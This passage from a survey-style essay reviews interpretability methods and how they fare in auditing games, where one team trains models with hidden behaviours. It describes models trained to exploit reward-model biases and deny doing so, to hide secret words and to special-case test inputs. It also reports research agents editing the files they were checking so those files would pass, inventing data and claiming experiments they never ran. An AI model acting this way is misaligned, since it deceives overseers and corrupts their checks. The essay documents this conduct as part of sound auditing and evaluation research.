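Li and colleagues call bucketing a "structured program search" rather than a general solution to interpretability. Bucketing needs a description of the task and an explanation that is already partly right. If the starting IIA is at chance, they think the alignment is probably uninformative.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) makes the first requirement easier to meet with a method that finds where a network holds a variable without needing a complete algorithm for the task. To locate the variable for the right option's position in a multiple-choice question, researchers list the four answer labels and state that a swap should move the answer to the source's position. The method takes the expected answers from the network. On a standard benchmark, it did about as well as supervised alignment with the same amount of data and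 training. It could reduce the work in each pass of bucketing, but researchers would still have to think of the missing variable before they could list its possible answers.

Naming the difference between groups is often the hardest part. It was easy when the groups differed in o4 or in position, because the researchers had already labelled their inputs with those properties. In the language experiment, the sparse autoencoder features gave only weak hints, and reading the lists of cities helped more. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* groups inputs without any starting explanation, but people still have to work out what each group represents. If a network uses a distinction that matches no human concept, the method might produce clean groups that nobody can describe.

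Bucketing also can't help when a false explanation scores perfectly, since there are no errors to sort. It would probably have missed the pizza algorithm for this reason. Replacing one of the numbers, or the finished sum, should change the answer the same way whether the network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm. The two algorithms differ in how confident the network is, but the graph records only its answers.

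Other mechanisms would produce errors that don't divide the inputs into natural groups. Suppose that swaps between items in a list of ten work only when the items are at most two places apart. The largest cliques are then sets of three neighbouring items, such as items 1 to 3 or items 2 to 4. The search might return items 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9, with item 10 left over. A researcher might conclude that the network divides the list into blocks of three, when it actually represents position imprecisely.

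Finally, discarding the inputs that the network gets wrong can hide a mechanism that mainly causes mistakes. In the technician example, the stereotype changes the outcome only when the model answers "he", which is wrong. Bucketing would remove those prompts before it started. The stereotype might still show up in swaps between the remaining prompts, but the clearest evidence for it would be gone.

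## Do methods that start without named candidates find what nobody proposed?

Bucketing can't proceed when nobody can name the difference between two groups of inputs. Several other methods don't need a list of candidates. Researchers supply a network and some data, and get back a set of features, a set of weight components, a program or a paragraph of English. Each of these methods still has an implicit hypothesis set, limited by the form of its output and, in some cases, by the examples used to train it.

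### Features, weights and programs

Suppose a network places the seven days of the week on a circle, as some language models do, and adds three days by rotating the circle. A sparse autoencoder, which can only use fixed directions, can assign one to each day and reconstruct all seven points exactly with one feature active at a time. Its features would then represent individual days, such as "Tuesday" and "Friday", but none would represent the order of the days or the rotation.

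In practice the error is far from zero. In 2024, Gao and colleagues replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from 16 million features, and the model then predicted text only as well as one trained with about a tenth of the computing power. Engels and colleagues found that a linear formula could predict much of the error in the autoencoders they studied from the original activation, so those autoencoders were missing something systematic.

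The training data also affects which features an autoencoder finds. Kissane and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on general web text usually lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats had them. Another known failure of the method, listed in the survey by Barez and colleagues, is instability across random seeds. If two runs on the same network produce different features, a feature that appears in only one is weak evidence about how the network works.

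Even a perfect set of features would describe only what the network holds between steps, not the steps themselves. Parameter decomposition therefore starts from the weights. It writes the network's parameters as a sum of components,

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

and trains the components so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input, and each is as simple as possible. This can separate two mechanisms that share the same neurons, provided that different inputs use them. The modular addition networks would be harder. They use all their circles on nearly every input, so the demand for few active components gives no reason to separate the circles, and only the demand for simplicity does. The method also returns matrices, which somebody has to interpret.

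Program extraction goes furthest, because its output is already an algorithm. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to work in the 1990s that turned recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, into finite-state automata. An automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and a table of moves between them. Suppose a network reads zeros and ones and outputs whether the number of ones so far is odd. Researchers can run it on many sequences, group similar internal states, and record which group follows which. If they find two groups, and each 1 switches the network between them, they have recovered the algorithm without guessing it in advance.

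The automaton's form again limits what extraction can find. A network that checks whether brackets match may keep a running count of open brackets, which has no fixed maximum. If the test sequences never have more than five brackets open at once, the extraction will produce six states, one for each count from zero to five. That automaton would pass every test within the same limit, but it would not show that the network uses a general counting mechanism.

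### Asking a language model to read activations

Two recent methods produce ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Researchers write a prompt with a few placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and add a recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

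h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The scaling keeps v from being too weak or too strong, but it also discards v's length, so the oracle can't recover anything that the network stores only in that length.

The researchers trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about instructions the model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words before or after the recorded activations. They then tested the oracles on models that other people had trained to keep secrets. In one test, a model hinted at a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle identified the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method.

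That is a real improvement, but the other 79 per cent of answers were wrong, and the oracle's output doesn't show which ones. Karvonen and colleagues point out that it was not trained to express uncertainty. They also say that it gives up mechanistic understanding for convenience, since it produces an answer without the steps behind it. Somebody also has to think of the question, and one such as "Does the model believe the user is Russian?" already contains the hypothesis.

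Natural-language autoencoders (NLAs) don't need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a short text z, and the reconstructor tries to recover h from the text alone. Training reduces the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

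where AR is the reconstructor. The finished versions recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

An NLA can return any text of up to about 500 tokens, but in practice its initial training narrows this hypothesis set. The verbaliser produced nonsense without preparation, so the researchers first trained it on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Claude to read a passage and list the four or five features a language model would use to predict the next words. The NLA therefore began with one language model's guesses about which features another might use, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

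NLAs also produce false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA's output included a source that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check these claims against the passage, but nobody can check claims about the model's internal reasoning that way.

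Some mechanisms may be impossible to put into words. A model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, may be unable to describe the trigger. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also say that NLAs can't currently reveal which algorithm a model runs or how it combines information across layers. For example, an NLA might show that a network represents 17, 25 and 42, but not whether it carried the one when adding.

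### CHIVE

In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether such tools help to explain behaviour that nobody planted. They built a procedure called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which works in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
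2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers, picks out unexpected behaviour, and writes a yes-or-no question that identifies it.
3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new answers each time, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. **Verify.** A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and weakly supported investigations are dropped.

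In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function, randomNum, with parameters named max and min. The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers, for instance by saying 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had led it to the wrong range.

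Karvonen and colleagues use the measured results as ground truth instead of the written explanations, because many of the explanations are probably incomplete. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard the claims in between. The false claims are plausible, since each concerns an edit that the investigating agent chose to try.

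A second agent then estimated the probability that each claim was true. It always saw the conversation, and in some runs it could also call an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. The table shows results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is the chance that the agent gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

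| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool did better than reading the conversation, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. The team found the same with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and with different numbers of tool calls. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising each tool's prompts and settings, but this didn't help. The team had reason to want a better result, because Karvonen had led the work on activation oracles and the other three team members had helped create NLAs.

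The tools did influence the agents. With the NLA, Opus changed its verdict on 16 per cent of the true claims and 10 per cent of the false ones, usually to "this edit won't matter". Its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false ones, so the changes roughly cancelled out.

In one example, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool elsewhere in the prompt. Without the NLA, the agent noticed this and leaned towards the right answer. With the NLA, it concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity, because the NLA's output was full of references to famous streamers and xqc is one.

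The NLA's output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. A language-model judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only three (0.6 per cent) of the 479 claims whose edit changed the behaviour. Applying the NLA to every token, instead of only those the agent had chosen, raised this to just 1.2 per cent. Vaguer hints appeared for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the agent could work out from the conversation.

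CHIVE explains behaviour by features of the prompt, not by the network's internal computation, as Karvonen and colleagues state in a footnote. Renaming max and min showed that the names mattered, but not how the network used them to produce a wrong range. A tool that revealed part of that computation would get no credit if the information didn't help predict the effect of an edit. The test also excludes patching and other interventions, because they would be too close to running the experiment.

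Another limit is that every claim in the test began as the investigating agent's idea. If a tool pointed to a cause the agent had never considered, the test would have no claim about it to score. CHIVE therefore measures whether tools help choose among hypotheses that a strong language model can already produce.

### Could the causes have been guessed?

Defenders of these tools might answer that their real use is to suggest hypotheses that other methods can check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give several examples from their work on Claude. In one, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt, and the NLA showed that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied. The researchers suspected, and later found, training data in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

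In an appendix, Karvonen and colleagues tested whether models could guess the causes reported in the NLA paper without using the tool. For four of the paper's case studies, they described the behaviour without its cause and asked Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, both trained before the paper appeared, for their five best hypotheses, ten times per case. A judge recorded where the published cause first appeared in each list.

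| Behaviour | Published cause | Opus 4.1: first guess | Opus 4.1: top three | Opus 4.5: first guess | Opus 4.5: top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in the wrong language | Mismatched training data | 9/10 | 10/10 | 3/10 | 6/10 |
| Ignores a tool's wrong result | Had already worked out the answer | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Completes a rhyming couplet | Plans the rhyme in advance | 2/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 | 10/10 |
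| Keeps repeating a wrong answer | Memorised a wrong answer in training | 10/10 | 10/10 | 6/10 | 10/10 |

Across all models, the first guess was right in 57 of 80 lists, and the cause was among the first three guesses in 74. In the last case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had suspected memorisation before they used the NLA.

This test is small, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which could have influenced the wording. Planning in poetry was also an earlier finding about another Claude model, so it may have been in Opus 4.5's training data. And listing five possible causes is much easier than knowing which one to believe. But the test undermines the most obvious examples of discovery. If a model can name the cause within three guesses, the cause was already in the hypothesis set of anyone who had thought to ask the model, and the tool helped select it.

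Karvonen and colleagues go further and expect that a frontier model could find an approximately correct hypothesis for almost any unexpected behaviour in 10 to 100 guesses. Four cases are too few to establish that, and a collection of published successes is unlikely to include causes that nobody can guess.

### Hidden behaviours that auditors did find

The best evidence for these tools comes from auditing games. In these games, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. In a 2025 game organised by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams uncovered a model's hidden objective.

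Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a language-model agent a variant of the same model. This variant was trained on invented research from Oxford about 52 biases of reward models, the systems that grade answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases and deny doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because the invented research claimed that reward models scored this higher. To succeed, the agent had to find both the odd habits and the fact that the model had learned of them as biases of reward models. Agents with an NLA could do this without access to the training data, and some NLA outputs named the Oxford study.

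That explanation came from neither the agent nor the NLA's training texts, so this is the closest any of these tools has come to finding something the investigator hadn't proposed. But the NLA began as a copy of the audited model, so it had also been trained on the invented research. The result also depended on the layer, since an NLA trained on a later one mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text didn't help, although in earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, agents had succeeded with one trained on the model's own data.

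To look for a more general pattern, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours across 56 models and gave an agent different tools to identify them. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised the rate to 58.0 per cent. It has another language model write varied openings for the audited model to continue, and does not use the audited model's internals.

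Tools that read or changed activations helped in some cases. One set of models had been trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, using documents that described that behaviour. The agent found this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs without special tools, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle. But on models with the strongest training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than without them.

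Sometimes the agent had a relevant clue but failed to interpret it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy but generating the right one is hard.

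This seems to contradict Karvonen and colleagues, who think that generating hypotheses is the easy part, but the tasks are different. In CHIVE, the agent knows what the model did and has to explain why. In an auditing game, it has to find out what is odd about the model, and the possibilities are much less restricted.

### Why planted behaviours are easier to see

Planting a behaviour in a model can leave traces that natural behaviours lack. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 models with planted behaviours to the originals. They averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts. Adding this average difference during generation made a model trained on false facts about baking write about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista. An agent given this information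 was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the training as one that could only chat with the models. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the tools' success depends on the training method. They planted three harmless behaviours, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to military matters, in seven ways. Although they adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often, the tools' success still varied greatly. Models were often harder to interpret when the researchers had mixed the behaviour into the original training data, which is closer to how real behaviours arise. Models that had learned the behaviour by imitating another model's answers were usually harder still.

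So a high score in an auditing game may partly reflect how the behaviour was introduced. In the secret-word test, for example, a good strategy is to look for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the prompt. That strategy can't explain the randomNum mistake, because its cause was in the prompt, along with many other possible causes.

### Pando

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) planted rules instead of topics or secrets. It trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten labelled fields. Each model learned a random decision tree that used one to four of the fields. Some models also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some learned to give false explanations based on other fields, and the rest learned no explanation.

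An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the model's other decisions. In most cases, it also saw one tool's output for the same ten inputs. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
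| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| No tool, but told the rule is a tree | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

The gradient method and relevance patching, a refined version of it, added about 3 to 5 points when the model's explanation was missing or false. The sparse autoencoder, circuit tracing and the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into words, gave no reliable benefit. When the model's explanation was truthful, relying on that explanation alone worked best.

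The last row is a simple program, with no language model, that generates decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten examples, and takes a majority vote. Without looking inside the network, it beat most of the tools and almost matched relevance patching in the final column. Knowing the right form of hypothesis helped about as much as using the best tool for examining the network's internals.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues also examined what the tools' scores depend on. For relevance patching, whether a field was part of the rule accounted for 56 per cent of the measured variation in scores. For the logit lens, it accounted for 2 per cent, while which field it was accounted for 47 per cent. The logit lens mostly showed that the model had read the word "colour", whether or not colour affected the decision.

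Pando's models were artificial too, so the conflicting results can't be explained simply by tools working on planted behaviours and failing on natural ones. What investigators are looking for may matter more. The successes mostly involve content, such as a secret word or the idea of a biased reward model, which a tool can find by reporting what is active. In CHIVE and Pando, investigators need to find a relation between part of the input and the output. The activations may show all the relevant content without showing which part the network uses.

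Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether activations lack this information or current tools fail to extract it. They tested no gradient methods, so the gains in Pando might carry over to natural behaviour. But those gains are modest. A coding agent spent about 25 hours trying 78 variations and improved on relevance patching by only one or two points. Gradients also showed only which of ten named fields mattered. When the rules used four fields, no method predicted more than 61 per cent of the decisions.

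Circuit tracing doesn't fit this account well. It is supposed to follow how a network uses information, but it helped the agent no more than the tools that report content. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues suggest that part of the problem may be how the agent receives such results, so a more capable investigator, or one that could run its own experiments, might learn more from the same graph.

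## Can language-model agents propose the mechanism themselves?

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) present HYVE, an agent that runs its own experiments. It looks at part of a network, guesses what that part does, tests the guess and tries again. HYVE is given an already located circuit and a few examples of the network's inputs and outputs, and has to work out what each component does and what task the network performs.

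### One hypothesis at a time

HYVE takes the components in turn and goes through three steps for each:

1. **Observe.** The agent writes code to record activations or attention patterns, then summarises what it finds. It may not intervene on the network yet.
2. **Hypothesise.** It proposes one claim about the component's role, in its own words.
3. **Validate.** It designs an intervention, such as an ablation or a patch, says what result the hypothesis predicts, runs the code, and decides whether the result supports or refutes the hypothesis. Its instructions tell it to choose "refute" if the result is ambiguous.

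One test network reads a list of tokens and outputs, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the list c, x, a, it outputs 0, 1/2 and 1/3. HYVE, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, observed that the first MLP's output for "x" was very different from its output for other tokens, and hypothesised that this MLP detects "x". It then replaced the MLP's output for "x" with its output for another token. The network responded almost exactly as if the token itself had changed, so HYVE accepted the hypothesis.

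When a test refutes a hypothesis, the agent goes back to step 2 with the refuted claim in its prompt and has to explain why the claim failed before it proposes another. After three failures, it keeps its latest hypothesis as a tentative explanation and moves on, so the final account can include a claim the agent has just refuted.

The loop also stops at the first hypothesis that survives, without checking whether a rival would have survived the same test. The fraction network has an attention head that averages the MLP's signal over all the tokens so far. In one run, the agent wrote that this head attends mainly to the "x" tokens. That can't be right, because an equal average over c, x and a gives the correct answer of 1/3, and any extra weight on "x" would push it higher. But one of the validation plans for this head consisted only of removing the head and checking whether the output got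 worse. The output would get worse under either description, so the test would support whichever one the agent thought of first.

### What the scores measure

Khan and colleagues tested HYVE on AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark they made from 84 small networks trained to follow known programs. They labelled each of the networks' 163 components with one of five tags and a short description of its role. Two language models scored HYVE's descriptions, and the lower score counted. The last two rows of the table come from people's ratings of the hypotheses and test plans for a sample of 17 components.

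| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component tags right | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Description quality (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Task descriptions right | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Hypothesis follows from observation (0 to 2) | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.41 |
| Plan tests the hypothesis (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

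The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because someone who tagged every MLP "mapper" and every attention head "aggregator", without examining any of the networks, would be right 64 per cent of the time. Those tags are correct for 72 of the 120 MLPs and 32 of the 43 attention heads.

A correct task description is also weak evidence that the agent understood the mechanism, because the agent can often guess the task from the examples. Khan and colleagues compared HYVE with Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 of the tasks. Claude Code used the same underlying model but had no prescribed loop. It got as many task descriptions right as HYVE did, but it intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in four it never loaded the network.

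That leaves description quality as the most relevant score, and the best agent reached 0.59.

### Is generation the bottleneck?

Khan and colleagues attribute most of the failures to validation. The three commercial models nearly always proposed hypotheses that followed from their observations, but their tests were often incomplete or their code crashed. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only about half of its code ran, whereas Claude's weaker tests nearly always ran.

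This doesn't show that generating hypotheses is easy. The paper notes that a hypothesis can follow from an observation and still be false. Better tests would reject more of the false hypotheses, but the agent would then have to think of the true one within three attempts. To find out whether generation is the bottleneck, we'd want to know how often any of the agent's hypotheses named the true role. The ratings in the table don't measure this.

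In another, more informative experiment, Khan and colleagues removed validation and used the first hypothesis unchanged. Description quality fell by only 0.01 to 0.07, so most of the score came from the first guess. Revising a refuted hypothesis, the part of HYVE that most resembles construction, added little, either because the first guesses were already good or because the later ones were no better.

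A benchmark of small networks with known algorithms can't show whether agents can propose unfamiliar mechanisms. These networks count, sort, match and compute fractions, and the average circuit has fewer than two components. A language model has seen many programs like these, so it could almost certainly propose the true mechanism. An agent could do very well on this benchmark and still never come up with something like the pizza algorithm for modular addition. HYVE also receives the list of components in advance, so it has no chance to notice that one is missing.

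### A backup head in Llama

The benchmark's networks are artificial, so Khan and colleagues also tried HYVE on an ordinary language model, Llama-3-8B, using part of the model that adds three numbers (A + B + C). They chose ten components, including four that appear to point towards the answer but make almost no difference when removed. Claude described eight of the ten correctly and the other two partly correctly. GPT-5.4 got six right. Gemini, which had the best descriptions on the small networks, got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that correlated with the answer for a cause.

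Claude revised its hypothesis about one attention head after an experiment refuted it. The head attends mostly to C, so Claude first proposed that it carries C to the end of the prompt. Removing the head made no difference, which refuted the claim. Claude then proposed that the head is a backup, needed only when two other heads that carry C are missing. It removed all three, and accuracy fell further than when it removed only the other two. Khan and colleagues took these measurements themselves and found that accuracy was 75 per cent without the main head that carries C, 41 per cent without both, and 12 per cent without all three.

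HYVE came closest to constructing a mechanism here, since the agent ended with an explanation it hadn't started with. But backup heads have been a familiar idea since Wang and colleagues found them in the IOI circuit. HYVE's standard prompt also states that every listed component matters to the task, so once removing the head had no effect, a backup role was one of the few possibilities left.

### Grading agents against experts

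No one has a verified account of how ordinary language models work, so the obvious way to grade an agent is to compare its explanations with those of human experts. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, did this for six published circuit analyses. After each round of experiments, their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, lists three to five hypotheses that could explain the results, then designs experiments to decide between them. It averaged 4.5 rounds per component. GPT-5, acting as judge, matched each of the agent's explanations to one of the roles the experts had described.

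The agent's explanations often agreed with the experts'. However, the same model did about as well when it read a fixed set of results once and couldn't run its own experiments. The experiments may still have helped in ways that the coarse grading missed. In the year-comparison task, for example, the experts had described just two roles, with attention heads finding the starting year and MLPs making the comparison. An agent that knows whether it is looking at a head or an MLP therefore already has a strong clue.

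Haklay and colleagues also found that the agent may have memorised some of the answers. When asked about the IOI circuit, Claude named the heads and their roles without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, recalled much of the circuit too. Claude's recall was easy to miss because during the analysis it never mentioned that it recognised the task and mostly didn't use the published terms. Khan and colleagues left the IOI networks out of their benchmark for this reason.

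To see how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Its accuracy on IOI barely changed until the shuffled results made up about 70 per cent of the mixture, then fell sharply. The fall shows that the agent was using the evidence, but its steady accuracy before then could have come from memory or from still finding the pattern despite the noise.

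An agent can make a good guess even without a memorised answer. Another of the six tasks uses prompts such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and asks what a box contains. Claude said it didn't recognise the published circuit, but it often described a similar high-level algorithm. Researchers have described only a small number of behaviours in detail, so an agent that has read their papers has few possibilities to choose from.

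The expert explanations can also be wrong or incomplete. The experts had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous token head", but in the agent's experiments it didn't consistently attend to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 passages of ordinary text, it attended most to the previous token only 42 per cent of the time. The experts had studied it on IOI prompts, where it may behave more regularly, but the label is at least too broad. In the task with boxes, several of the 40 heads labelled "value fetchers" didn't clearly fetch the value.

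An agent that finds something the experts missed may therefore lose marks for it, even though such a finding would show that agents can go beyond known explanations. The published account of the boxes task relies on heads that pass along the position of the correct box. Gur-Arieh and colleagues later found that a purely positional account was incomplete in the models they studied. If an agent had discovered a lexical mechanism in this circuit, the judge would have had no matching role to assign it to.

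Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no expert labels. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output, so a good grouping puts together heads that can be swapped with little effect. The experts' groups scored better than random ones on all five tasks tested, and the agent's groups usually scored in between. But the measure evaluates only the grouping, so an agent could score well even if it described every group incorrectly.

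### Rerunning the code

Directly checking an agent's evidence avoids some of these problems. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an evaluator agent that reruns the code behind interpretability research. It checks whether the conclusions match the results, whether the results can be reproduced, and whether they hold for new models or inputs. They tried it on 20 projects by agents and 10 by people.

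The evaluator agreed with human experts on more than 80 per cent of its checks. It caught 67 of the 87 failures the experts had found, and reported 51 more. Agreement fell to about 45 per cent when the evaluator did not have the code or was not allowed to run it.

Some agents drew conclusions that the evidence plainly contradicted. One concluded that its results strongly supported the known IOI circuit, although the circuit retained −4.2 per cent of the network's performance, meaning that it scored the wrong name slightly higher than the right one. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was repeating a conclusion it remembered. Another agent claimed to have found a circuit for handling unanswerable questions, but removing that circuit did less damage than removing random components.

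In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass, and sometimes played down negative evidence. The comparison with human experts is limited because the experts were three of the paper's authors and each project had only one human assessor.

Rerunning code can expose an explanation that fails its own tests, but it is less likely to expose an incomplete one that passes them. The clock explanation of modular addition would probably have passed, since the reported results were real. Trying new inputs is more promising, because longer lists revealed the gap in the positional account. But the evaluator's checks on new models were sometimes superficial, such as confirming only that early layers had a similar function.

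People who use agents for this work report the same tendency to overclaim. *You and Your Research Agent*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire about its own experience, describes agents that invented data when they couldn't download it, called a poor score a "meaningful signal", and mistook a bug that produced perfect accuracy for a breakthrough. Overclaiming is a serious weakness in a loop like HYVE's, which relies on the agent to refute its own ideas. Chenhao Tan's talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes an example of an agent that reported ablation studies its code didn't contain. Tan, who worked on the evaluator with Bai, argues that the hard part is now reviewing and trusting what agents produce, rather than getting them to run experiments.

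Goodfire uses a second agent as a critic, and sometimes sets several agents to work on the same question because they tend to try different approaches. Using several agents should widen the range of hypotheses, though agents built on the same model may overlook the same things. In the company's most striking example of a discovery, an agent asked to look for interesting features in a model of DNA picked out one for ribosomal RNA that researchers had already reported.

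### Newer models

More recent models are better at designing tests than at interpreting the results. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents, including Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a concept such as "Portuguese" or "cat" and had them find the feature that best represents it among the 131,072 in a sparse autoencoder. Kimi K3 scored highest of the agents, with 65.8 overall, compared with 85.6 for features chosen by experts. The best agents came close to the experts at finding features that respond only to the right texts (92.9 against 98.9), but fell much further behind when they had to use the feature to change what the model wrote (31.5 against 57.8).

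For "cat", Claude Opus 5 tried phrases such as "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", found that a promising feature was only detecting the letters c-a-t, and rejected it. For "Portuguese", it wrote sensible comparison texts in English and Spanish, but then chose a feature that responded more strongly to the English text than to the Portuguese one.

This benchmark still tests selection. The agent is given a concept and a fixed dictionary of features, and only has to pick one of the features. Tan and colleagues list open-ended hypothesis generation as future work.

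Other systems try to stop agents from settling on an answer too early:

- Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, have an agent propose competing hypotheses about a feature and test them with targeted prompts.
- In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), the agent has to check its first answer against competing hypotheses and unresolved questions before it makes a final submission.
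- *Mechanist* (2026) describes a system that retests supported conclusions with different methods, datasets or models. Its hypotheses draw on a store of published findings, which gives it more ideas but also ties it to what people have already thought of.

Comparing rival explanations is better than accepting the first one that survives testing, but it can backfire if they all leave out the same thing. Cang (2026) demonstrated this in *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, using a problem from outside interpretability. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol had to find a formula linking an output to three inputs, and could choose two new measurements in each of 12 rounds. The true formula had a tall, narrow peak covering 7 per cent of one input's range, and the starting data missed it.

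Both agents began by fitting smooth curves without a peak. These curves gave similar values in the region of the peak and differed elsewhere, mostly near zero. An agent that measures where its candidates disagree therefore has no reason to measure at the peak. Measurements at random points would have landed in the peak region in 82 per cent of trials. Sonnet measured there in 59 per cent of its 32 trials and found the right formula in seven. GPT-6.1-Sol, which kept more closely to the points of disagreement, measured there in only one trial and never found the formula.

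The agents rarely proposed a peak until they had measured one. Before any measurement in that region, the two agents together proposed formulas of roughly the right form 12 times. Afterwards, Sonnet alone did so 144 times. In a larger set of Sonnet trials, it solved all ten in which it had measured at three or more places across the peak. So it could construct the missing term once it had data that its existing candidates couldn't explain. But a peak is a familiar shape, so this doesn't show that an agent could construct an unfamiliar kind of mechanism.

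A simple procedure did better at finding the peak. It always measured the midpoint of the widest untested interval, without fitting any formula, and reached the peak region in all 32 trials. An interpretability agent could borrow the idea by trying inputs unlike any it has tested, even when all its hypotheses predict the same result for them. This would be harder because Cang told the procedure which of the three inputs to vary, whereas nobody knows in advance which dimension of a language model's prompts to vary.

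## How can one test whether a method notices a missing mechanism?

To measure how often a method detects that the true mechanism is missing from its hypothesis set, researchers need to know in advance which mechanism, if any, a network uses. They can build a network around a mechanism they choose, or randomise a network's weights so that it has no relevant mechanism.

### Compiling a program into weights

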